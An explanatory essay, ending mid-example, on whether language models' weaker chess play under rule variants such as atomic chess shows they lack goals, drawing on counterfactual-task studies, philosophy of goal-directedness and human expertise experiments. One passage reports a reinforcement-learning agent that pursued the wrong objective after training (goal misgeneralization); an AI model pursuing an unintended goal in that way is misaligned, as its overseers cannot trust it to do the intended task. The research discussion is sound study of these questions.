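# Why weaker play under changed rules does not by itself show that a player has no goal

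## Rule-variant tests and the conclusion drawn from them

Atomic chess is ordinary chess with one change: every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece, and every piece except pawns on the neighbouring squares. Taking an undefended bishop with a rook wins a piece for nothing in ordinary chess, but in atomic chess the player also loses the rook, and the queen if it is next to the bishop. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 under both sets of rules on 200 positions in which the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Both are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, including chess moves in written notation. The models play ordinary chess at a respectable level, but their moves under atomic rules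 gave away 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances as their moves under ordinary rules. The prompt stated the atomic rule word for word, according to Co and Konuganti's *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the difference.

A rule-variant test compares how well a player does in the *standard game* and in a *rule variant*. The standard game is the familiar form, which the player has trained on or practised for a long time. A rule variant changes a rule, the starting position or the winning condition, and the *capability drop* is the resulting decline in the quality of play. Co and Konuganti attribute the drop they found to "policy-level memorization", meaning roughly that the models rely on habits of move choice from ordinary chess instead of reasoning from the changed rule. The drop does not by itself support the broader conclusion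 that the player was never trying to win and only produced moves resembling those of players who were.

### What the tests were built to show

Chess players had a version of this test before language models existed. *Go-Go-Go* (2026) explains that Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start of each game so that memorised openings are no longer useful. Memorisation is a greater concern with language models because outsiders rarely know what the training text contained, so a correct answer may be one the model worked out or one it had seen in training.

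Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, turned the idea into a general method. They took eleven tasks, most of them unrelated to games, and gave each a "default" form and at least one "counterfactual" form that calls for the same kind of reasoning under altered conditions. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in default arithmetic but 100 in base 9. They describe a task as a function f_w that takes an input x to an answer y under a "world" w, which stands for the conditions people normally take for granted. Their method changes w, whereas an ordinary exam changes only x. A solver with a general procedure should do about as well in either world, provided the two are equally hard, while a solver whose procedure fits only the default world should do worse in the counterfactual one.

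A model might also fail because it did not understand the new condition. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, an easier question about the changed world. For base 9, the model only has to say which number comes after a given one. In the 2024 version of their paper, GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly. When told to think step by step, it scored 98.2% on two-digit addition in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

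In the chess task, the model judges whether the first four moves of a game, two by each side, are all legal, rather than playing a game itself. In the counterfactual version, the knights and bishops have swapped starting squares. In one opening from the prompts, White advances the king's pawn two squares, Black advances the king's pawn one, and then each side moves a bishop out through the gap. These moves are legal in ordinary chess. They are illegal after the swap, because knights stand where those bishops stood and the bishops are blocked by their own pawns. Of the 400 openings in each test, half were legal only in the standard set-up and half only in the swapped one, so guessing would score about 50%.

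| Model | Standard, direct answer | Swapped, direct answer | Standard, step by step | Swapped, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 50.0% | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.1% | 54.4% | 60.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude (v1.3) | 59.2% | 50.0% | 60.2% | 50.4% |
| PaLM-2 | 48.0% | 51.5% | 48.5% | 51.2% |

Only GPT-4 scored far enough above chance under the standard rules for its score to fall much when the rules changed. The other models were already close to guessing, and PaLM-2 was guessing, so their results are little use for judging the effect of rule changes. Low baseline scores are a general problem when testing language models on chess. When *LLM CHESS* (2025) matched 44 models against an opponent that moved at random, only those with reasoning abilities scored above 50%.

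GPT-4 scored perfectly on the comprehension check, so it could name the squares where the knights and bishops now stood. But it did not simply keep using the old set-up when judging the openings. Each opening is legal in exactly one of the two arrangements, so a model that ignored the swap and judged as well as before would have scored about 12%. GPT-4's score of 53.6% looks more like guessing, or like a mix of the old and new set-ups in which the errors roughly cancel.

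Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' abilities rest at least in part on procedures that work only under default conditions. The qualification "in part" is needed because the models beat chance on the counterfactual form of most tasks, and models that did better on the default form usually did better on the counterfactual form too. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%, which suggests that it had some arithmetic ability to transfer. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some variants may be inherently harder, and that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they had little time.

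In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the larger of two models fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems that contradict familiar rules. When told to subtract and add before multiplying and dividing, it kept using the usual order. The paper concludes that models prioritise recitation over reasoning. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) kept the rules but changed the positions, comparing well-known openings with boards of randomly placed pieces. At its lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions and 51.6% of the random ones. Pleiss and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise.

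These conclusions all concern where a skill comes from and how far it extends. The tests were not designed to establish the further conclusion that the player has no goal. The chess task of Wu and colleagues was a yes-or-no question about legality, with nothing to win. To infer from a low score that a player has no goal, one has to assume that success measures trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, observe that AI researchers often equate goal-directedness with task performance, and object that performance is arguably more a reflection of capability.

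### Goal pursuit, capability and recall

*Goal pursuit* means choosing actions because they lead toward an outcome, so the choices change when the way to the outcome changes. A commuter who takes another street when the usual one is closed is pursuing a goal, while one who absent-mindedly sets off for the office on a day off is acting out of habit. Psychologists make a similar distinction. As Everitt and colleagues summarise the research, habitual behaviour is relatively insensitive to the value of its outcome, while goal-directed behaviour involves selecting actions by their outcomes.

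*Capability* is what a player can achieve when it uses all its skill. A nine-year-old who learned chess last week may try as hard as she can to beat her grandfather and still lose every game, because she has the goal of winning but lacks the capability. Her grandfather could checkmate her whenever he liked, but he leaves his queen where she can take it because he would rather she won a game. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with toy blocks. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the tallest tower, but it can still be fully goal-directed if it does its best with the measurements it can make.

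*Recall* means producing moves that fit familiar positions without choosing them for their effect on the result. Someone who has learned ten opening moves from a book, with no idea what any of them is for, plays those ten exactly as a grandmaster would, and the difference shows only on the eleventh. Grandmasters memorise openings too, but they drop a prepared move when an unexpected reply has turned it into a blunder. So a remembered move counts as recall in this sense only if it depends on the familiarity of the position and nothing else.

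### Three explanations of a capability drop

Suppose a player in atomic chess takes an undefended bishop with its rook and blows up its own queen. One explanation is that the player has no goal and only repeats moves it remembers. In the games it learned from, rooks took undefended bishops in similar positions. On this account, the player had no goal in ordinary chess either, and its habit of taking those bishops just happened to win there.

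Another possible explanation is that the player is trying to win but lacks the skill. It looks for a way to blow up the enemy king and overlooks that its own queen is within the blast. Beginners lose queens to similar oversights in ordinary chess, even though they want to win.

The player may also be competently pursuing the *old objective*, the winning condition of the standard game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) report a similar case from a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on levels in which a coin always lay at the far right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent dodged enemies and obstacles as capably as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, though an observer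 who counted only coins could not tell the two apart.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization therefore requires more than low reward on the intended task. On average, the agent's observed path τ must also satisfy p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if it came from some agent pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if it came from a "device", a policy that optimises nothing. This second condition depends on what the agent did along the way, which a final score does not record.

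Mixtures are possible, and perhaps likely for language models. A player might recall its opening moves, start calculating once the board looks unfamiliar, and value its pieces throughout as if captures were still safe. The mixture could vary by position, so evidence of recall in the opening would not show how the player chooses its moves in the endgame.

### The variants

Some variants rule out one of the three explanations. In Chess960, the pawns start as usual and the pieces behind them stand in random order, the same for both sides, with the king between the rooks and the two bishops on squares of opposite colour. The swap used by Wu and colleagues is one of the 960 arrangements this allows. The aim is still checkmate, so a player who keeps the old objective has the right one, and keeping it cannot explain a drop in performance.

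Atomic chess only partly changes the goal. According to Lichess' *Atomic*, a player who explodes the opposing king wins at once, regardless of any checks on the board. Ordinary checkmate still wins too. No capture may explode the capturer's own king, which means a king cannot capture. A player who looks only for checkmate is pursuing a valid way to win, but missing what may be a much shorter one.

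Horde completely replaces the objective of standard chess for one side, Black. White still has to checkmate Black, but plays with only 36 pawns. Because White has no king to checkmate, Black has to capture all the pawns and, as *Horde Chess* specifies, any pieces they have promoted to.

### Measures of play

A *legal move* is one that the rules permit in the position on the board. Checking whether a move is legal does not require judging how good it is, but it is easy to make mistakes. For example, a pinned piece may not move if that would expose its own king.

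An *engine* is a chess program that evaluates positions, usually by searching through possible moves and replies. Stockfish, the best known, plays far better than any human. It cannot play the variant Horde, because Black's aim in Horde is not checkmate. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) therefore used a related engine, Fairy-Stockfish, for Horde in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*.

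*Centipawn loss* is how much a move worsens the player's position by an engine's estimate, in hundredths of a pawn. Pleiss and colleagues compute it as

loss = min(max(0, evaluation before − evaluation after), 1000).

If a player is ahead by a pawn and a half before a move and by half a pawn after it, the move has lost 100 centipawns. A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, one that loses 50 to 100 is a noticeable mistake, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of about 12 per move in familiar positions and 299 in scattered ones, where the loss was roughly the value of a knight or bishop per move.

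Pleiss and colleagues score an illegal move as 1000 because it immediately loses the game under the rules they apply. An average can therefore mix poor choices with illegal moves, and a player who picks legal moves at random may score better than a model that chooses sensibly but sometimes breaks the rules, so they also report the loss over legal moves alone. Co and Konuganti apply the same idea but count lost winning chances instead of pawns.

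*ChessQA* (2025) describes the *Elo rating* as "the standard chess rating system that quantifies player strength". A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. A lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of about 76%. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of opponents. The chess model that Mészáros and colleagues trained reached 1550 in standard chess, 1571 in Chess960 and 1178 in Horde on the Lichess server, which uses a refined version of the Elo system. These ratings placed it above 48.5% of players in standard chess, 42.9% in Chess960 and 8.4% in Horde, so its highest rating did not correspond to its highest percentile.

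## Why the conclusion does not follow, premise by premise

The argument from a capability drop to a missing goal is short:

1. If the player were pursuing the win, it would adapt to the new rules.
2. The player did not adapt to the new rules.
3. So the player was not pursuing the win.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. But the premise about what a player pursuing a goal would do is false as stated, and testing the player under changed rules does not establish the premise about what this player did.

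### Wanting to adapt and being able to

The premise that a player pursuing the win will adapt to changed rules needs the added condition that the player is able to adapt. The player must know about the change, see what it implies for the position on the board, and have enough time to work that out. A driver from Paris who rents a car in London wants to keep left, but may still turn out of a junction into the right-hand lane. Human chess experts and chess engines also play worse after some rule changes, though nobody doubts that they aim to win.

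With the condition added, the argument proves less. Let G stand for "the player is pursuing the win", A for "the player is able to adapt" and D for "the player adapts". The premise becomes (G and A) → D. If D is false, G and A cannot both be true, but one of them still can be. To conclude that G is false, we must separately show that A is true.

Co and Konuganti stated the new rule in the prompt, but this covers only part of A, because a player can recite the explosion rule and still fail to apply it to the board.

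Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that a model's consistent failures may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, move through grids one step at a time toward a marked square. The share of optimal steps fell steadily as the grids grew and the walls became denser. But when they changed a grid without changing its difficulty, by rotating it, mirroring it, or swapping the start and the finish, they found no statistically significant difference on any measure. The instruction to reach the square stayed the same throughout, and it would be odd to conclude from the lower scores that the model was trying to reach the square in small grids but not in large ones.

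### Playing worse and failing to adapt

Centipawn loss and win rates measure how good a player's moves are, not whether they changed because of the new rule. A player that notices captures have become dangerous might adapt badly, by no longer capturing at all, and lose to an opponent who clears a path to its king.

In the swapped-pieces test by Wu and colleagues, the swap affected GPT-4's answers but did not make them right. To show that a player did not adapt, a tester has to compare which moves the player chooses in the same position under both sets of rules, not only how good those moves are.

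Even if both premises hold, they show only that the player is not pursuing the win as the variant defines it. Someone who plays Black in Horde and tries to set up a checkmate is not pursuing that win, because White has no king. But this player still has a goal, which is checkmate, the objective of standard chess. The conclusion therefore does not show that a player has no goal in the variant, and it gives even less reason to think the player never had one in the standard game.

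### How much evidence a drop provides

A drop in play under the changed rules is still some evidence of recall, but the more likely a player with a goal was to show the same drop, the weaker that evidence is.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that recall and pursuit of the win look equally likely before the test, at 0.50 each. A player that relies on recall will almost always get worse under new rules, say with probability 0.95. A player that pursues the win with narrow skill, meaning skill that works only in the standard game, will usually get worse too, say with probability 0.80. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of recall after a drop:

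P(recall | drop) = (0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The drop has raised the probability that the player has no goal only from 0.50 to 0.54, because both kinds of player were likely to produce it. Now suppose separate tests show that the player has the skill the variant calls for. A player with that skill who was trying to win would rarely get much worse, say with probability 0.10. The calculation becomes 0.475 / 0.525, or about 0.90. The drop is the same size in both cases, so the increase from 0.54 to about 0.90 comes from the evidence about skill.

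On the first set of numbers, someone who is 90% confident of recall before the test will be about 91% confident afterwards. Nearly all of that confidence predates the test, even if the person feels that the test settled the matter.

Adding positions of the same kind does not help much either. Testing 200 positions instead of five makes it more certain that the drop is real, but a player with narrow skill would fail in most of the 200 for the same reason, so the extra failures are not independent evidence of recall. A different kind of test can help more. Arghal and colleagues used rotated grids, which make the task unfamiliar without making it harder, so a drop there would be much more surprising from an agent that was heading for the square.

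The calculation also leaves out the old objective. Suppose recall, pursuit of the new win and pursuit of the old objective each start with a probability of one third, and that a player pursuing the old objective gets worse with probability 0.95. If the player's skill is narrow, a drop raises the probability of recall from 0.33 to 0.35. If tests have shown that the player has the skill, a drop raises it only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.95), or about 0.48. So when a variant changes the winning condition, even a player shown to have the skill is still slightly more likely than not to have some goal after a drop.

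### Many goals fit the same moves

The 0.80 in the example is an assumption about how someone who wants to win would play, not something learned from watching the player. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone cannot replace such assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the agent wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation. An observer sees π and tries to work out which p and R produced it, so that p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. They assume that the observer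 already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation would not help.

A capture in atomic chess shows how this works. Chess players usually count a bishop as worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Suppose a player can take an undefended bishop with a rook, or move the rook away. The player's own queen stands next to the bishop. By the ordinary count, the capture gains 3. Under atomic rules it gains 3 and loses 14, for a net loss of 11. The player takes the bishop. At least four combinations of goal and planning lead to that move:

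| Goal | Way of planning | Rating of the capture (retreat = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain material | Ignores explosions, picks the highest-rated move | +3 |
| Lose material | Ignores explosions, picks the lowest-rated move | −3 |
| Lose material | Counts explosions, picks the highest-rated move | +11 |
| None | Takes undefended pieces out of habit | No rating |

A further test can rule out some of these. In it, the rook can take an undefended enemy queen on an otherwise empty part of the board. This exchange gains 4 points of material even under atomic rules. A player who counts explosions and wants to lose material will leave the queen alone, while the other three will take it.

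But a player who wants to gain material and picks the highest-rated move will make the same move in every position as one who wants to lose material and picks the lowest-rated move. Reversing both the goal and the planner cancels out. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R). A player with no goal can also match any other player move for move, given a long enough list of habits.

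An observer who chooses explanations by simplicity alone could decide that a player has no goal when it does have one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs takes almost no extra code, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. A reward of zero, which means no goal, combined with a planner that just outputs the policy is among the simplest pairs. They also argue, though they do not prove, that the description people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify all of the agent's particular biases.

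They suggest that looking at how the agent reaches its decision may help. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that he is ahead. She calls in both cases. If she wants the money, her program calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half. If she wants to flatter him, it calls when that chance is below one half. Anyone who can read the program can tell the two motives apart, provided the variables mean what their names suggest.

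The theorem does not make the strange pairs plausible. We can mostly dismiss a chess player who wants to lose and always chooses what looks like the worst way to do it. But we do so because of what we believe about players, not because of anything in the moves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and think that people rely on them all the time when judging one another. In chess, one such assumption is that a player who wants to win and sees a checkmate in one move will play it. Anyone who says that a language model has a goal, or that it has none, needs assumptions like this.

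### Aiming at something and never reaching it

In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers ran into a related problem when they tried to define goals purely in terms of behaviour. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes the basic idea that a system is goal-directed if its behaviour is both *plastic* and *persistent*. Plastic behaviour reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent behaviour compensates for disturbances along the way. A falcon hunting in a field meets both conditions because it heads for its prey from wherever it starts and changes course when the prey moves.

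Both conditions refer to an outcome the system actually reaches, but a system can have a goal it never reaches. A homing missile that follows a decoy was still aimed at its target, and chemists can spend years looking for an element that does not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, among others, raised this problem of goal failure in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and in a later book. In one of his examples, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. If the definition requires the goal to be reached, the cat has no goal. Without that requirement, the definition needs some other way to establish that the cat is after a mouse, since it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared.

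The premise that a player pursuing the win would adapt to new rules can be false even when the player has that goal. It is the same kind of conditional as the claim that if a mouse came out, a cat that wanted it would chase and catch it. Tugby gives counterexamples to such conditionals. The cat's owner might offer it some salmon just as the mouse appears. Someone who wants to open a door might give up on seeing how formidable the lock is, and someone trying to lift a heavy weight might pull a muscle at once. In each case the goal is present, but the predicted behavior does not follow. Like the weightlifter, a player may want to win at atomic chess but be unable to do what winning requires, because they cannot keep track of the explosions.

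Tugby compares these cases with what philosophers say about dispositions such as fragility. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to start a chain reaction, but it will not do so if boron rods absorb the radiation. The rods block the effect without removing the disposition. He explores the view that what a system would do is a symptom of its goal, and that the symptom can be missing when the goal is present.

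A real case comes from a well-known experiment in developmental psychology. Babies find a toy several times in one hiding place, watch an adult hide it in another, and then reach for the first place again. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, argue that the babies still meet the criteria for goal-directed behaviour, and explain the mistake as poor coordination between the babies' goals and their habits of movement.

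### Whether anything could count against pursuit

If lack of skill can excuse any failure, it is reasonable to worry that the claim that a player is trying to win can't be refuted. Tugby makes a similar complaint about attempts to save the conditionals with a clause such as "unless something prevents it". The clause is trivially true if the only evidence that something prevented the outcome is that the outcome did not happen. In the same way, "it would have adapted if it had been able to" is empty if the only sign of inability is the failure to adapt.

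The answer is to measure ability separately, preferably before the game. A tester can ask the player which pieces a given capture would remove, or which of two positions is better under atomic rules, without asking it to choose a move. Once there is an independent measure of ability, several results would count against pursuit of the win:

- The player can say exactly which pieces a capture would destroy, but in its own games it keeps making captures that destroy its queen.
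- It plays the same moves when the tester tells it to lose.
- Its moves depend on how familiar the board looks. Changing what wins the game, while leaving the board alone, makes no difference to them.
- Its mistakes do not serve any identifiable outcome, including the old objective.
- After losing a piece that its plan depended on, it carries on with moves that only made sense while it had the piece.

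None of these five results would be decisive alone. A player that ignores an instruction to lose may have misread it, or may want to win so much that it disobeys. But each explanation is a further claim that a tester can check. If a player produced all five results, the hypothesis that it is repeating familiar moves would predict its play at least as well, in every respect, as the hypothesis that it is trying to win.

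### Whether adapting is part of being an agent

On some accounts, having a goal means adapting to change, so a player who fails to adapt has no goal by definition. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of choosing actions if those actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two results swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will now choose left.

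Kenton and colleagues' own definition requires that the mouse be aware of the change and that the agent's policy be able to respond to it. Their proof that the method correctly identifies agents assumes that every agent plays optimally whatever the change. A player with narrow skill does not, so the proof does not cover the players at issue here.

Testing a single rule variant also cannot rule out a goal's influence under their method, which varies how the world works and looks for any two settings that lead to different behaviour. One difference is enough to show that the goal influences a decision, but ruling this out would require the behaviour to stay the same across all the settings. A player that ignores explosions in the variant may still change its plan in ordinary chess when the opponent blocks a checkmate.

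By Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether we include the process that produced it. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would go on as before if someone altered its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat systems trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with rewards, the same way. The finished policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer changes, but the training process is.

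A language model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, normally stay fixed during a game. If "would adapt" includes retraining, bad play under new rules has little bearing on agency, since the same model might play atomic chess well after training on enough atomic games. The objection therefore needs a stricter reading, in which the player has to adapt without retraining. A language model can sometimes do that, because it can read the new rule in the prompt. The sixteen worked examples that raised GPT-4's base-9 score, for instance, involved no retraining. Anyone who uses the stricter reading has to say how many examples and how much thinking time the player gets, since a model might pass with sixteen examples and fail with none. In that case, the examples probably helped the model use a skill it partly had, rather than giving it a goal.

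### Whether there is a fact about goals at all

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) takes the more radical position that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement only shows how well a particular model of agents fits the system.

One argument is that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad goals. A mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or a full stomach. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. A chess program that heads for checkmate might be pursuing checkmate in particular or a win of any kind. The difference may never show in ordinary chess, but it matters a good deal in atomic chess, where exploding the king also wins.

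Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside simple systems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network. That conclusion seems too strong. Sorting artificial data points into two groups is a very minimal kind of goal, and the raw weights may be the wrong place to look. Arghal and colleagues looked instead at a model's activations, the values it computes while running, and recovered a rough map of the grid that included the agent's position and the goal's location. This shows that information about a goal can be found inside a model, though it does not prove that the model had a goal.

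Even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right, the argument from a capability drop is no stronger, because "this player has no goal" depends on the observer's model just as much as "this player wants to win" does. A tester can still investigate which description better predicts the player's behaviour. "It wants to win but overlooks explosions" and "it repeats familiar moves" predict different moves in some positions, and the tester can write the predictions down before the game. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to such practical uses, as long as people state the assumptions behind them and apply the methods in suitable settings.

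### Good play without a goal

The opposite mistake is to take good play in a variant as proof that the player has a goal. A good result may be an accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that blocks a pipe very well because it happens to be the right size, but would not adjust if the pipe were wider. Behaviour that looks flexible can also mislead. Tugby's book *Teleology* (2024) discusses a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back to the same spot whichever way it is pushed. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent within the bowl, but most people would not say that it is trying to get anywhere. Tugby allows that it might be called goal-directed to a very low degree.

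Success under changed rules is weak evidence of a goal when the player could hardly have failed. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the mouse's cheese with a black hole, so that the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. Chess variants are less extreme, but in some of them a player can succeed by habit. In Chess960, bringing the pieces out early and getting the king to safety is still usually a good idea. In atomic chess, a player that captures whenever it can will sometimes win immediately by taking a piece next to the enemy king, without having looked for the win. The variant may also be less new to the player than the tester thinks. People have been playing atomic chess online for years, and a language model may have been trained on their games.

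The invented numbers from before can also be used to work out how strongly good play would support a goal. If the probability of a drop is 0.95 under recall and 0.80 under pursuit with narrow skill, the probability of no drop is 0.05 under recall and 0.20 under pursuit. If the player does well in the variant, the probability of pursuit therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80. Good play would then be much stronger evidence for a goal than bad play was against one. But this assumes that habits from the standard game hardly ever work in the variant. If recall leads to good play 60% of the time and pursuit 70% of the time, good play raises the probability of pursuit only to 0.54. A tester who wants to credit a player with a goal therefore needs a variant in which the old habits rarely work.

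## Players whose aim is known and who still play worse after a change

A *comparison player* is one whose aim we know from something other than its results, and who faces the same kind of change as the player under test. For example, we know a chess master's aim when the master agrees to look for the shortest checkmate, and we know a chess engine's aim because its programmers built it to win. If players like these also play worse after a change, then a player pursuing a win does not always adapt. The size of their drop also gives a rough idea of how much worse a player can get while still pursuing its aim.

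### Experts under new rules

In 1989 the psychologists Frensch and Sternberg had experts and novices play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Some alterations changed how the game looked, and others changed its deeper structure. According to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, the structural changes hurt the experts more than the novices, while the changes in appearance hurt the novices more. The usual explanation is that the experts' procedures had become automatic and got in the way of new ones. The experts still played the altered game better than the novices.

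So the experts had more trouble adapting and still got better results. They had spent years getting good at bridge, so their trouble adapting is unlikely to mean that they wanted to win less than the novices did. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2020) gives a stronger version of the finding, in which any rule change generally hurt the experts more than the novices. On either account, players who wanted to win got worse because the rules changed.

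*Expertise as mental set* describes a study that found the same pattern in accountants. Experts were less likely than novices to apply a tax law correctly when it disallowed some standard business deductions. The accountants had just read about the law, much as Co and Konuganti's models had the explosion rule in their prompt. Kilov gives the example of professional baseball players, who routinely hit balls travelling at over 153 km/h but could not hit the pitches of the softball champion Jenny Finch. The players were presumably trying to hit the ball, which was larger than a baseball and travelled at about 110 km/h.

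### A familiar solution in the way

A rule change alters many things at once. Some psychologists have kept the rules of chess and made a much smaller change, often to the position of a single piece.

The idea comes from an experiment that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, in which people solved puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The same method worked for the first five puzzles. The next two also had a shorter solution, but over 80% of the participants kept using the longer method. Luchins then gave them a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed. In a control group that had skipped the five introductory puzzles, 5% failed. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

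Saariluoma (1990) looked for the effect in chess, in experiments that Bilalić and colleagues summarise. He gave six players positions that had a best solution and a more familiar but inferior one. They chose the best solution 11% of the time and the familiar one 67% of the time. A second group of six, matched for skill, got the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. They found the best solution 69% of the time. Someone who saw only the first group's 11% might have concluded that these players couldn't find the best solutions or weren't really looking for them.

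Twelve players is a small sample, and few of them were very strong. Saariluoma had also asked players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking further. Each group saw only one version, so nobody could check whether a player who missed the best solution was able to find it. Bilalić and colleagues designed experiments to deal with these problems.

The main chess problem had two solutions. One took five moves and used the smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a player sacrifices the queen so that an enemy piece blocks its own king's escape. The other took three moves but was less familiar. A second version looked almost identical, but one of Black's bishops stood on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate and left only the three-move solution.

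The experts had ratings three to five or more standard deviations above the average graded player. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings are spread.) They saw the version with both solutions and were told to find the shortest win, think aloud and take as long as they liked. Those who missed the shorter, three-move solution then saw the version without the smothered mate. A group of weaker players saw only that version, to show how hard the three-move solution was on its own.

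| Experts, both solutions available | Found the shorter one | Weaker players, only the shorter one available | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | Class C | 0% |

The players in each row are about three standard deviations apart in skill, so the weaker player would normally have no chance in a game. The stronger players lost that advantage when the board had a familiar solution, the smothered mate. Every expert who had missed the shorter solution found it once the smothered mate was removed, so they all had the necessary skill.

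In a second experiment, experts were asked simply for the best move in five more ordinary tactical problems. All of them solved the fifth, which was much easier. On the first four, Grandmasters and International Masters found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Players three standard deviations weaker than each group, working without the familiar alternative, found it 91%, 66% and 47% of the time, respectively.

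These failures are hard to blame on a lack of effort. In the recordings from the mate problem, every expert noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who failed searched for a median of eight or nine seconds, and those who succeeded searched for seven to ten. The grandmasters all found the shorter win without searching longer than the others, so the failures don't seem to come from giving up too early, even though eight seconds is short for a player with unlimited time. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the source of the inflexibility "is not motivational" and attribute it to what the players had in memory and how easily it came to mind.

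Twelve other experts saw both solutions and guessed how many players would find the shorter one. They guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. So experts who had already seen the answer greatly underestimated how often players trying to find it would fail. Someone who is sure that any player trying to win at atomic chess would see the explosion coming may be making the same mistake.

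Habit can also stop a player from making a good move they already know. For a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited twelve specialists in one line of play. In the first position a standard plan worked, and in the second, moving one piece to a different square made the plan bad. All twelve solved both positions. In the third, that piece was still on its new square, but other small changes made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players mentioned it and then dismissed it.

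The effect gets weaker with skill. Grandmasters mostly avoided it, and Candidate Masters avoided it too when the better solution was easy enough. So if a player is known to be far stronger than a problem requires, a familiar alternative is a poor explanation for why it missed the answer.

### Removing the familiar move

These experiments suggest testing any player that does badly in a rule variant by disabling the familiar move, changing nothing else, and seeing whether good play returns.

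Suppose a player's rook in atomic chess can take an undefended bishop, which would blow up the player's own queen. Its knight can take a defended pawn beside the enemy king. In ordinary chess the second capture would lose a knight for a pawn, but in atomic chess it explodes the king and wins at once. The player takes the bishop. The tester then shows the player the same position with a pawn added between the rook and the bishop, blocking that capture.

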